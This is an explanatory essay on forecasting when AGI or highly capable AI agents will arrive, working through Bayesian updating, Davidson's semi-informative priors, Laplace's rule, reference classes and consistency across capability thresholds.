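# Setting a Prior Probability for Highly Capable AI Agents, and the Argument from Simplicity

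## Stating the event and what the prior leaves out

A prior probability, or prior, is the probability that someone gives to a claim before taking a stated body of evidence into account. People who forecast artificial intelligence need one when they ask how likely it is that a highly capable AI agent will exist by some date. An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, over many steps and with some independence. Because the event has no past cases to count, forecasters look at how long researchers have tried and how comparable technologies fared, or they appeal to general principles about which sorts of thing are likely to exist. They then raise or lower the prior based on evidence about current AI systems.

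AI research conventionally dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and one of its aims from the start was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, asked what probability of success someone should assign if they knew how much effort had gone into the field since then but nothing about how the machines worked. A different argument can lead to a much lower prior. A very capable agent seems very complicated, and complicated things seem improbable until somebody shows otherwise. If that reasoning holds, anyone forecasting that such agents will soon arrive needs strong evidence.

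### How evidence moves a prior

The probability of a claim after a person takes the evidence into account is the posterior. To get there from the prior, a forecaster needs the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which set the chance that something happens against the chance that it doesn't:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

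Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that a certain kind of system will exist by the end of 2036. Then a research result appears that she considers three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Her odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. A result that she considers equally probable in both cases has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change her odds, however impressive it is. If she forgets that she has already counted the first result and multiplies by three again, her odds become 9 to 9, or 50%, without any new information.

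The same arithmetic can also be used in reverse, to infer the strength of evidence from a change in probability. Inc. Russia reported in late 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. The revision came amid a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics, many of them not yet independently checked. His odds went from 1:1 to 65:35. If news of these results was the only reason for the change, he treated it as about 1.86 times as probable in a world where AGI arrives by 2028 as in one where it doesn't.

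### The threshold and the date

A forecast needs a date and a capability threshold, the level of performance a system must reach for the event to count as having happened. Forecasts omit the threshold more often than the date. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* grades its own predictions a year later, and the last of the nine predictions in its 2026 edition was "AGI 2027", with no definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), compares this with the practice of an expert panel called LEAP. LEAP's forecasters had a definition: a system that outperforms top-decile experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Their median year was 2050. Because the 2027 forecast has no definition, nobody can tell how far the two forecasts disagree.

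Forecasts for similar-sounding definitions can differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports on a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

The table below adds definitions from two Google DeepMind papers, *From AGI to ASI* by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), and from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025).

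| Threshold | What the system must match or exceed | Range of work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Any human, at no greater cost | Virtually any cognitive task | Davidson |
| AGI | The median human | Most cognitive tasks | Genewein and colleagues |
| Exceptional AGI | The 99th percentile of skilled adults | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Shah and colleagues |
| High-level machine intelligence, weaker wording | A typical human | Most human professions | Sarma and colleagues |
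| High-level machine intelligence, stronger wording | Humans in general | Every task | Sarma and colleagues |
| Transformative AI | No human yardstick: a change at least as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution | Not specified | Sarma and colleagues |
| Superintelligence | The best humans, by a wide margin | Virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project |
| Superintelligence | Large, well-coordinated groups of experts | Virtually all tasks and domains | Genewein and colleagues |

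*Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (Caporal, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived". Whether he was right depends a good deal on which row's definition of AGI one uses. Davidson's wording is a sensible default because it specifies the breadth of the work and caps the cost.

Davidson's definition of AGI doesn't require an agent, though. A collection of narrow programs working together would count, even if none of them pursued goals of its own. Sarma and colleagues likewise point out that a system could meet an economic definition of AGI without pursuing goals autonomously. So a prior for AGI isn't automatically a prior for a highly capable agent, and a forecaster who means agents has to include goal pursuit in the definition of the event.

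Transformative AI differs from the other entries in the table because it is defined by its effect on the world. Sarma and colleagues distinguish a capability's first existence, probably inside the company that developed it, from its wide deployment and from measurable social change. A prior for the first capable system covers only the first of these. They note that productivity gains from electricity in American manufacturing came two to four decades after its first adoption, though software spreads much faster. On their account, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major labour impact until 2045 may both be correct. The prior also leaves out the other meanings of "timelines" that Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *Quickly, There's No Time*: the time until humans drop out of AI research, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, until AI systems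 are visibly in charge, and until everyone is dead.

The highest thresholds need the most care, because people with better tools get better at everything. Genewein and colleagues therefore require a superintelligence to at least outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Without a limit on technology, the experts could first build a superintelligence of their own and use it to match the one being judged.

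Some forecasts are also conditional. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI system able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Anyone who thinks a slowdown is fairly likely would give the event a lower probability without that condition.

### The cut-off for evidence

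"Prior" and "posterior" are defined relative to a body of evidence, so a forecast also needs to state a cut-off for the evidence it uses. Davidson, who is unusually explicit about his, imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and received yearly updates on how much research and computing went into AI, plus the fact that nobody had yet built AGI. He calls the result a prior because it leaves out everything about how AI systems work and how far they have come. He concedes that it is technically a posterior, since it takes into account that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020.

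The cut-off date affects the probability even when the underlying assumptions stay the same. In one of Davidson's settings, the chance of success in the field's first year is 1 in 300. That setting implies a chance of about 21% that AGI arrives by the end of 2036 when estimated from 1956, but only 4% when estimated from the end of 2020. Davidson reports the 4%, and the 21% follows from his formula. The probability falls because, by the end of 2020, most of the years in which AGI might have arrived had passed without it, and each of those failures also made success in the next year look somewhat less likely.

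A forecast from late 2026 is a posterior, because it already takes in the measured abilities of actual systems. Such forecasts can change within months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of newly tested models. The November forecast rested mainly on a report in which METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. Using that forecast as a prior and then updating on the METR report again would repeat the mistake of the forecaster who reached 50%.

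A calendar date doesn't fully specify the evidence either. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and that the company redacted the most important data from what they published. METR's staff and their readers therefore had different evidence on the day of publication. In the same month, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the popular charts badly overestimate the length of tasks AI systems can complete in real work. Two careful people with the same prior could hold very different probabilities at the end of November 2026 because they had read different sources or trusted them differently.

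### Three questions that sound alike

With the event and the evidence settled, a forecaster can still answer the wrong question.

The existence question is whether anyone will have built a system above the threshold by the date. A single such system makes the answer yes, however many weaker ones exist.

The frontier question is how capable the best system will be by the date, and its answer is a probability distribution over capability levels. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives an example in which he extrapolated the trend in AI capabilities from March 2025 to the end of 2026, and his numbers turned out too low. A full answer to the frontier question also answers the existence question at every threshold, because some system exceeds a threshold exactly when the best one does.

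The random-draw question is what a program or mind would be like if someone picked it at random from all the possible ones. It doesn't involve a date. The answer depends on how likely each program is to be picked. Because there are infinitely many programs, they can't all have the same positive probability, so someone has to choose how to weight them.

The random-draw question and the existence question can have very different answers. A person picked at random almost certainly can't run a marathon in under two hours and ten minutes, but in any normal year somebody does. If each of *n* independent draws has a chance *q* of passing a threshold, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is about 63% when *q* is one in a million and *n* is a million. AI developers also search for programs that perform well and keep those, rather than drawing at random.

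### The argument from simplicity

The suspicion that very capable agents are improbable because they are complicated seems to have no canonical statement. Reconstructed, it runs:

1. More capable agents are more complex.
2. More complex things are less probable a priori, that is, before any evidence about them.
3. Therefore, more capable agents are less probable a priori.

"Complex" must mean the same thing in both premises, and it must mean something other than "improbable". People sometimes call a claim simple only because it commits them to little, as "it will rain this week" is simpler than "it will rain on Tuesday afternoon". In that sense, the second premise is true by definition and gives no information about agents. The usual independent measure of complexity is description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces an object. Under this measure, the first premise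 is that the shortest program for a more capable agent is longer than the shortest one for a less capable agent. The second premise is a rule for assigning probability, typically one that halves the probability for each added bit.

The Legg-Hutter score, a well-known measure of machine intelligence that inspired the levels used by Genewein and colleagues, also involves simplicity. It averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, giving more weight to simpler ones. This weighting applies to the tasks, so we can't use it to infer the length of the agent's own program or the probability that the agent exists.

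The argument from simplicity seems to answer the random-draw question, because its conclusion is about how probability spreads over possible agents, and neither premise includes a date, a developer or a number of attempts. Applying it to the existence question requires a further premise about how the programs people build relate to all possible programs.

### The order of work

A forecaster who wants a number that other people can check would go about it like this:

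1. Write down the event: the threshold, whether the system must be an agent, the date and any condition.
2. Choose the cut-off, and list which evidence falls on each side of it.
3. Calculate a starting probability from the record of effort so far and from a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to the event for their frequency to guide its probability.
4. Spread that probability over levels of capability, so that the answers for different thresholds fit together.
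5. Test each proposed discount, whether for complexity or for the extraordinary influence such a system would have, and keep only those that bear on the event as written.
6. Update on the evidence beyond the cut-off, counting each piece once.
7. Turn the posterior into a timeline, and combine it with the chance of harm given such a system if the aim is a risk estimate.

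## Calculating a prior from decades of unsuccessful effort

A forecaster can estimate the probability of AGI from a count of past failures to build it, using an old method from probability theory. Dividing successes by attempts doesn't work because nobody has built AGI, so the answer would be zero, as it would have been for powered flight in 1902.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and he took every value of that chance between 0 and 1 to be equally likely at the outset. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is then

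(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

*Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gives an easy way to remember the calculation, which is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then take the fraction of successes.

To apply the rule to AGI, let each calendar year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 be a trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures and no successes, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. If 2021 failed as well, the chance for 2022 was 1/67, and so on. The chance that all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 fail is

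65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

because every denominator except the last cancels the next numerator. That leaves 1 − 65/81, or about 20%, for AGI by the end of 2036.

Davidson works through this calculation to show why he rejects it. At the start of the field, the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within the first ten. Anyone at Dartmouth who knew how long ambitious research projects usually take would have considered those numbers absurdly high. Because the rule starts so high, its forecast is still too high after 64 failures.

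The early numbers also depend on how long a trial lasts, which shouldn't matter. The chance of success in the first decade is 99% with one-month trials, 91% with one-year trials and 83% with two-year trials. The forecast for 2021 to 2036 stays at about 20% even with monthly trials, because by then the failures outweigh the starting assumption.

### Four inputs

Davidson kept the repeated trials but let the forecaster choose four things that the calculation above had fixed:

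- The first-trial probability is the chance of success assigned to the first unit of effort, before any failure. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes controls how slowly failures lower the estimate. In Laplace's rule it is 1.
- The start time is the date from which failures count. Failures before it carry almost no information about the chances afterwards.
- The trial definition fixes how much effort makes one attempt. It could be a year, or some amount of research or computing.

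The formula for the next trial follows from the idea of imaginary observations. Write ftp for the first-trial probability and *v* for the number of virtual successes. If *v* imaginary successes are to make up a fraction ftp of all the imaginary trials, there must be *v*/ftp imaginary trials. Now add *n* real failures. There are still *v* successes, but the total has risen to *v*/ftp + *n*, so the chance that the next trial succeeds is

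*v* / (*v*/ftp + *n*) = 1 / (1/ftp + *n*/*v*)

With ftp = 1/2 and *v* = 1, this is Laplace's 1/(*n* + 2). A beta distribution describes the forecaster's beliefs about the unknown chance, and each failure adds one to its second parameter. *v* need not be a whole number.

In the denominator, 1/ftp measures how hard the task looked before anyone tried it, and *n*/*v* measures how much doubt the failures have added.

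When *v* = 1, the cancellation that simplified Laplace's product works here too. The chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is

*m* / (1/ftp − 1 + *n* + *m*)

Before any failures, the probability of AGI within *m* years reaches 50% when *m* equals 1/ftp − 1. A first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore implies a 50% chance of AGI within the first 299 years of work. After 64 years of failure, the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/364, and the chance that no AGI arrives in the 16 years from 2021 through 2036 is 363/364 × … × 378/379, which is 363/379. The probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is thus 1 − 363/379, or about 4%. This is roughly a fifth of what Laplace's rule gives, and the two calculations differ only in their first-trial probability.

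The following figures are calculated from the same formula. If 2026 also ends without AGI, the chance for 2027 will be 1/370, after 70 failed years. For the ten years from 2027 to 2036, the probability is 1 − 369/379, or 2.6%. This is lower than the 4% for 2021 to 2036 almost entirely because the period is ten years instead of 16. For the 16 years from 2027 to 2042, the probability is 4.2%, the same to one decimal place as for 2021 to 2036.

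The long record of failure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Sixty-four failures lower an initial yearly chance of 1/2 to 1/66, but they lower one of 1/300 only to 1/364, a fall of less than a fifth. The record should therefore greatly lower the estimate of someone who was very optimistic in 1956, but barely change that of someone who expected the work to take centuries. Davidson concludes that a prior below about 5% for 2036 must come mainly from a low first-trial probability.

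### How much the smaller choices matter

One way to choose the number of virtual successes is to check how much failure changes the estimate. Suppose the yearly chance starts at 1/100 and 50 years pass without success. With 0.1 virtual successes, the chance drops to 1/600, which Davidson considers a wild overreaction, since 50 failures are not very surprising when the yearly chance is 1/100. With 10 virtual successes, it drops only to 1/105, and to 1/110 after 100 failures. He thinks this is too small a change for someone who had little idea how hard the problem was. With one virtual success, the chance is 1/150 after 50 failures and 1/200 after 100. He favours values between 0.5 and 1.

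His main alternative to a 1956 start time is 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's. The table gives his probabilities of AGI by the end of 2036, using calendar years as trials.

| First-trial probability | 1956 start, 1 virtual success | 1956 start, 0.5 virtual successes | 2000 start, 1 virtual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.4% | 12% |
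| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

Moving across a row changes the answer by less than a factor of two, while moving down a column changes it by a factor of four to eight. The two inputs with smaller effects work by changing how much the failures lower the probability, and failures lower it little when the first-trial probability is low.

### Choosing a reference class

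Nobody can observe a first-trial probability directly. A forecaster has to find a reference class, see what share *q* of its members succeeded within *m* years, and work backwards. With one virtual success,

1/ftp = 1 + *m*(1 − *q*)/*q*

If a quarter of comparable projects succeed within 100 years, the first-trial probability is 1/301. If half succeed within 50 years, it is 1/51.

Choosing the first-trial probability this way also keeps the length of trials from affecting the result. Suppose the reference class gives a 10% chance of success in the first 20 years. The first-trial probability is 1/181 for yearly trials and 1/2161 for monthly ones, and both give a 5.3% chance of success in the first decade.

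Davidson uses four reference classes and finds one most relevant: ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 examples with a median completion time of 75 years, which taken at face value would imply a first-trial probability of 1/76. But the list includes only successes, so he adjusts for fields that haven't succeeded by assuming a 25% chance of success within the first century, which gives 1/300. His optimistic estimate from the same class is 1/50, and he doubts that anyone could justify a value below 1/3000.

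Two of the classes set upper limits on the yearly probability of AGI. The first is technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020. If ten of them would transform society, and a sensible person expects fewer than 0.5 of them, on average, to arrive in a decade, then none can have a very high yearly probability. He puts the limit at 1/100 but has little faith in the exact figure. The second is past technologies that transformed work and society. He assumes there have been two and spreads the probability of such an event across history in proportion to technological progress. AGI must be less likely in a given year than a transformative technology of any kind, so this gives a limit of 1/130.

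The last class is notable mathematical conjectures. The research project AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year of research. This class has the best data of the four, but Davidson considers it the least informative because proving a conjecture isn't much like building AGI.

He combines all this by judgement rather than by formula and gets a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 ("perhaps higher") as his best guess. He calls all the arguments fairly weak and accepts that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

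That seems right, since the most relevant class has only 11 members, which he picked himself, and the class with proper data hardly resembles the forecast event. Still, the procedure is worth copying for other technologies. Using several poor classes that limit the answer from different directions is safer than relying on a single class that happens to give a precise number, and a class that includes failed projects is more informative than a list of successes.

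### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year is a crude unit of effort because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson's alternative is to define a trial as a 1% increase in the field's cumulative researcher-years. He uses percentages because he doesn't know how much research AGI will take, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred.

An economic model of research due to Charles Jones supports this choice. In the model, the level of technology *A* improves at the rate

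d*A*/d*t* = *δLA*^*φ*

where *L* is the number of researchers, *δ* is a constant, and *φ* measures how much earlier progress helps or hinders later work. If *φ* is below 1, as the history of research suggests, *A* is proportional to a fixed power of total researcher-years. Each 1% increase in research then raises *A* by the same percentage. The remaining assumption is that equal percentage improvements in AI technology are equally likely to lead to AGI.

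When the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, the number of trials per year is constant, and faster growth means more trials. Davidson set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, would get the same forecast as it did when each calendar year was a trial. He then used the number of peer-reviewed papers to estimate AI's actual growth at 11%, which gives about two and a half times as many trials per year. The 64 failed years then count as about 160 trials and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40, so the estimate becomes 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%, double the earlier figure. If the field had grown at only 3%, the estimate would fall to 3.2%.

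Anyone who chose 1/300 already expecting AI to attract researchers unusually quickly would count that growth twice by making this adjustment.

If larger training runs drive progress, a trial can be defined as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. To convert between research and computation, Davidson used an OpenAI analysis, which found that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total researcher-years would have roughly doubled in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation.

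He also assumed that computation became 10¹¹ times cheaper between 1956 and 2020, that the largest training run of 2020 cost $4.6 million, and that the price of computation would fall another hundredfold by 2036. He tried both $100 million and $100 billion as the cost of the largest run in 2036.

These inputs give about 59 doublings by 2020, starting from one dollar's worth of computation in 1956, and another 11 or 21 by 2036. The starting median of 299 years corresponds to about 18 doublings of research at typical growth, and so to about 91 doublings of computation. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 11/(91 + 59 + 11), or 7%, with the smaller budget and 21/(91 + 59 + 21), or 12%, with the larger one.

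Davidson also tried anchoring the prior to biology. One version gives AGI an even chance of arriving by the time a training run matches the computation in a human brain over its first 30 years, about 10²⁴ operations. Another gives it an even chance by the time a run matches all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations, and starts counting failures only once runs reach 10²¹ operations. The evolutionary version yields a higher probability of AGI by 2036, about 17% against 12%, even though its target is far larger, because it starts counting so late that it includes almost no failures.

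His methods give an average of 15% for computation. Half of the weight in that average is on a late start, which treats failures before the 2010s as uninformative, so a person who doubts that assumption should use something closer to 10%.

### Mixing the rules

When several rules are defensible, a natural approach is to give each a weight and average the probabilities they produce. The weights have to change as failures accumulate, because a rule that made early success likely predicted those failures less well than one that didn't.

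Davidson uses the example of a button to show why the weights on competing hypotheses need to be revised as evidence comes in. The button either makes a sound on half of all presses or never makes one, and no one knows which. Someone who gives each possibility 50% and never revises those weights will put the chance of a sound at 25% on every press. Over three presses, that implies a 58% chance of hearing at least one sound, which contradicts her belief that there is a 50% chance the button never makes one.

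Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 for AGI. The chances of reaching the end of 2020 without AGI were then 12%, 61% and 94% respectively. Multiplying each weight by the corresponding chance and rescaling gives new weights of 7%, 36% and 56%. With these weights, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed equal.

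The same scheme can include the possibility that AGI can't be built at all. Failure is certain if AGI is impossible, so each year without AGI raises the probability that it is. An initial probability of 20% rises to 23% by the end of 2020 if the first-trial probability is 1/300, and to 67% if it is 1/10. Davidson considers an increase that large a good reason to avoid first-trial probabilities above 1/20.

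His final estimates combine everything so far.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a late start | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
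| Probability of AGI by the end of 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Probability of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The low and high columns are fairly extreme because each pushes several inputs in the same direction. The central estimate is 8% for 2036 and only 20% for 2100 because it assumes that growth in AI research slows to the historical average after 2036 and that spending on the largest training run stops rising, so trials become rarer. If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%.

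### Objections

If each calendar year counts as one trial, the framework assigns AGI its highest chance in the first year, 1957, when nobody could have built it. Davidson agrees that this is unrealistic. He defends the framework in his appendices and in a reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who wrote one of three academic reviews of the report.

One remedy is to start the count later, say in 1966. Another is to model AGI as several separate achievements, which makes early success very unlikely but gives similar forecasts after a few decades. His more basic reply is that the framework doesn't need the trials. With one virtual success, it is equivalent to a direct belief about how much effort AGI will require, in which the probability that success comes on trial *n* is about *β*/(*β* + *n*)², where *β* is 1/ftp − 1. A forecaster can judge whether that curve is reasonable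 without believing that AGI arrives through yearly random trials.

Davidson expects that any other curve with the same initial optimism and the same response to failure would change the 2036 figure by less than a factor of two, though he admits he hasn't proved it. His preferred range of first-trial probabilities covers a factor of ten, so the choice of first-trial probability adds more uncertainty than the shape of the curve, even if he is somewhat wrong about the curve.

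It's also unclear when the trials began. People have tried to save themselves work for as long as there have been societies, so a sceptic might start the count in 5000 BC. If every year since then counts equally, the probability of AGI by 2036 drops to about 0.2%, but this assumes that AGI was as likely to be built in a Bronze Age year as in 1990. When Davidson weighted earlier years by population, by economic growth or by growth in French income per person, the years before 1956 counted for a total of between 139 and 220 modern years, and the estimate with a first-trial probability of 1/300 came to about 3%. With one virtual success, an earlier start has the same effect as a lower first-trial probability. For example, starting at 1/10 and then seeing ten failures gives the same probabilities as starting at 1/20 now.

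The choice of reference class is harder to defend. Reviewers suggested others, including hard business problems and "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" such as immortality, teleportation, cheap gold from lead and flying to the moon. This last class would greatly lower the first-trial probability, though not to zero, since people have reached the moon.

Davidson prefers his own classes because AGI is a central aim of a serious scientific field and most experts consider it feasible in principle, neither of which is currently true of a goal like the philosopher's stone. These reasons justify a higher probability for AGI than for immortality, but they don't settle whether it should be 1/100 or 1/1000. The estimate for 2036 is about 9% with the first and about 1.5% with the second. He proposed testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but he hadn't done this,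 so the method has no track record.

The academic reviewers objected less to the size of the estimate than to its form. One complaint was that the decimal place in the draft's final answer, 7.3%, hid how vague the inputs were. Davidson thinks that only the first significant figure is meaningful. The economist Robin Hanson opens his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting mathematical papers that state their assumptions at the outset with papers in which readers have to dig for them. If he had Davidson's draft in mind, the criticism still partly applies to the published version. For instance, readers learn only from a footnote and an appendix table that the 15% weight on a late start in the central estimate comes entirely from the evolutionary version of the computing rule.

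Another reviewer objected to summing up so much uncertainty in a single probability. We would assign a 50% probability of heads both to a coin known to be fair and to a coin of unknown bias, although we know far more about the first. The alternative is to keep a set of probability distributions, each with its own weight, and choose the action that limits regret. Regret is the gap between what an action yields and what the best action would have yielded.

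Maximising the average payoff and minimising the worst regret can recommend opposite choices. Suppose that investing in AI safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Of five equally weighted views, four hold that AGI is far away and one that it is near. On average, investing is worth 3/5 and not investing is worth 1, so a person who maximises the average doesn't invest. But the worst regret from investing is 1 and the worst regret from not investing is 2, so a person who minimises the worst regret invests. Anyone who intends to act on the forecast should therefore keep the whole range and not only its centre, although this doesn't make 8% the wrong prior.

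### How to spot a misuse

A quick way to check such a calculation is to work out what it implied for the early years. Epoch AI reports Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, but that is his probability of AGI by 2036 with calendar-year trials. A reader who put 4% into the formula as the first-trial probability would get 15% for 2036, which doesn't look wrong. The error is obvious in the early years, because a first-trial probability of 4% makes AGI more likely than not by the early 1980s.

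Another warning sign is the claim that something that has lasted a certain number of years will probably last about that many more. This claim implicitly uses Laplace's rule. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. It would be silly to predict that it will last only one more month, because we know that most buildings last much longer. This reasoning works only when something has already lasted far longer than anyone first expected.

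It's also a bad sign if the same inputs would make miracles likely. The philosopher's stone and the arrival of the Messiah shouldn't get 4% by 2036, and they don't when the method is applied carefully, because the search for them began long ago, few people now work on it, no scientific field has them as a realistic goal, and the initial weight on impossibility should be much higher. Plugging in 1/300 anyway skips the step of checking whether they fit the reference class.

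The framework also fails when someone is confident that AGI will be reached by a certain point. Suppose she is sure that AGI needs at least 10²⁰ operations and 90% sure that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰, and she treats each tenfold increase as a trial. With one virtual success, the formula puts more than half of the probability below 10²³, near the bottom of her range. Spreading the probability evenly across the tenfold steps would express her view far better.

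Finally, the method is a poor substitute for direct evidence. It would be a mistake to use it to predict the release of a phone whose maker has announced the date, or to argue that a large settlement on Mars has a sizeable chance of existing next year when no one has begun to build it. Davidson accepts that his own estimates for the years just after 2020 were too high, because he thought the AI systems of the time were plainly a long way from AGI.

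## Spreading the probability over levels of capability

Davidson's central estimate of 8% by the end of 2036 applies to one threshold, his own definition of AGI. Some forecasters care about something weaker, such as a system that can run a small business, or something stronger, such as one that outperforms every human expert. They need a probability for each threshold, and these probabilities have to be consistent with each other.

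### "At least this capable" and "exactly this capable"

Imagine a scale on which any system that reaches one level has also reached all the lower ones. If the best system in 2036 is at level 4, it is also at least at level 3. Every future in which somebody reaches level 4 is therefore one in which somebody reaches level 3, so reaching level 4 can't be the more probable of the two. For any level *d* above a level *c*,

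P(best system is at or above *d*) ≤ P(best system is at or above *c*)

This follows from the rules of probability and not from anything about AI, so a forecast that breaks it contains a mistake.

The rule leaves open how far the probability falls from one level to the next. A forecaster who gives four successive levels 90%, 89%, 88% and 87% follows it, and so does one who gives them 90%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.09%. The first forecaster thinks that whoever reaches the lowest level will almost certainly reach the rest by the date, while the second thinks each level is a serious new obstacle. To choose between them, we need a view of how the levels are related.

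The probability that the best system is at *exactly* some level doesn't have to fall at all. Here is a consistent forecast, with the remaining 10% on systems below level 1:

| Level | Best system is at least this capable | Best system is exactly this capable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 80% | 10% |
| 3 | 70% | 60% |
| 4 (the highest) | 10% | 10% |

"Exactly level 3" is six times as probable as "exactly level 1", even though "at least level 3" is less probable than "at least level 1". Someone might assign these probabilities because she expects the methods that reach level 1 to reach level 3 soon afterwards, but thinks level 4 needs a new idea.

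The argument from simplicity concludes that more capable agents are less probable a priori. This could refer to agents with at least a given level of capability, or to agents with exactly that level. On the first reading, the conclusion is true without any premise about complexity, or at least the probability never rises as the level increases, but the drop may be too small to matter. The conclusion could be false on the second reading, so it needs an argument.

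The ordering also holds only when the harder threshold includes everything in the easier one. Davidson's AGI and the "exceptional AGI" of Shah and colleagues don't meet this condition. Exceptional AGI requires more skill, but a system could have that skill and still fail Davidson's definition because it costs far more than human workers.

### Moving the goal

Davidson considers whether his framework would make the same forecast for a chess grandmaster program or a superintelligence as for AGI, which would be a serious fault. He replies that the forecast depends on the inputs, chiefly the first-trial probability and the initial weight on the goal being impossible. A different goal calls for different reference classes. For example, technologies that transformed society are a poor guide to a chess program, and technologies that a serious field is explicitly trying to build are less relevant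 to superintelligence than to AGI. But he admits that these judgements are highly subjective and may not change when the goal changes slightly.

That leaves room for inconsistency. A forecaster who picks fresh reference classes for every goal could easily end up with a higher probability for superintelligence than for AGI. It is safer to calculate one probability and get the next by multiplication:

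P(superintelligence by 2036) = P(AGI by 2036) × P(superintelligence by 2036, given AGI by 2036)

This assumes that the superintelligence also meets the cost limit in the definition of AGI. The second factor has to allow for the possibility that AGI arrives only in 2035, which would leave little time to reach superintelligence by 2036. If a forecaster sets this factor at one half, the 4.2% that Davidson's formula gives with calendar-year trials becomes 2.1%. In his framework, that is equivalent to lowering the first-trial probability from 1/300 to 1/679. The first-trial probability has to fall by more than half to halve the forecast, because the years of failure reduce a smaller starting probability proportionally less.

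### More abilities, more conditions

One natural argument for making the probability fall steeply as capability rises is that each added capability is another condition an agent could fail to meet. An agent that can plan, remember, converse, write software and learn from a few examples has to meet five conditions, while an agent that can only converse has to meet one.

The conjunction rule gives the probability that several things all happen:

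P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and so on for longer lists. No factor can exceed 1, so adding a condition never raises the total. But it lowers the total only to the extent that the new condition might fail *when all the earlier ones have been met*.

Suppose that each of the five abilities has a 60% chance of arriving by some date. If they are independent, meaning that the arrival of one gives no information about the others, the chance of all five is 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%. If they always arrive together, because a single advance produces all of them, the chance is 60%. With the same separate probabilities, the chance of all five could even be zero if success with some abilities came at the expense of others.

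An intermediate case is probably more realistic. Suppose a forecaster thinks current methods are equally likely to work well, giving each ability a 90% chance of arriving, or badly, giving each a 30% chance. In either case, the abilities arrive independently of one another. Each ability still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance of all five arriving is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.3⁵, or about 30%.

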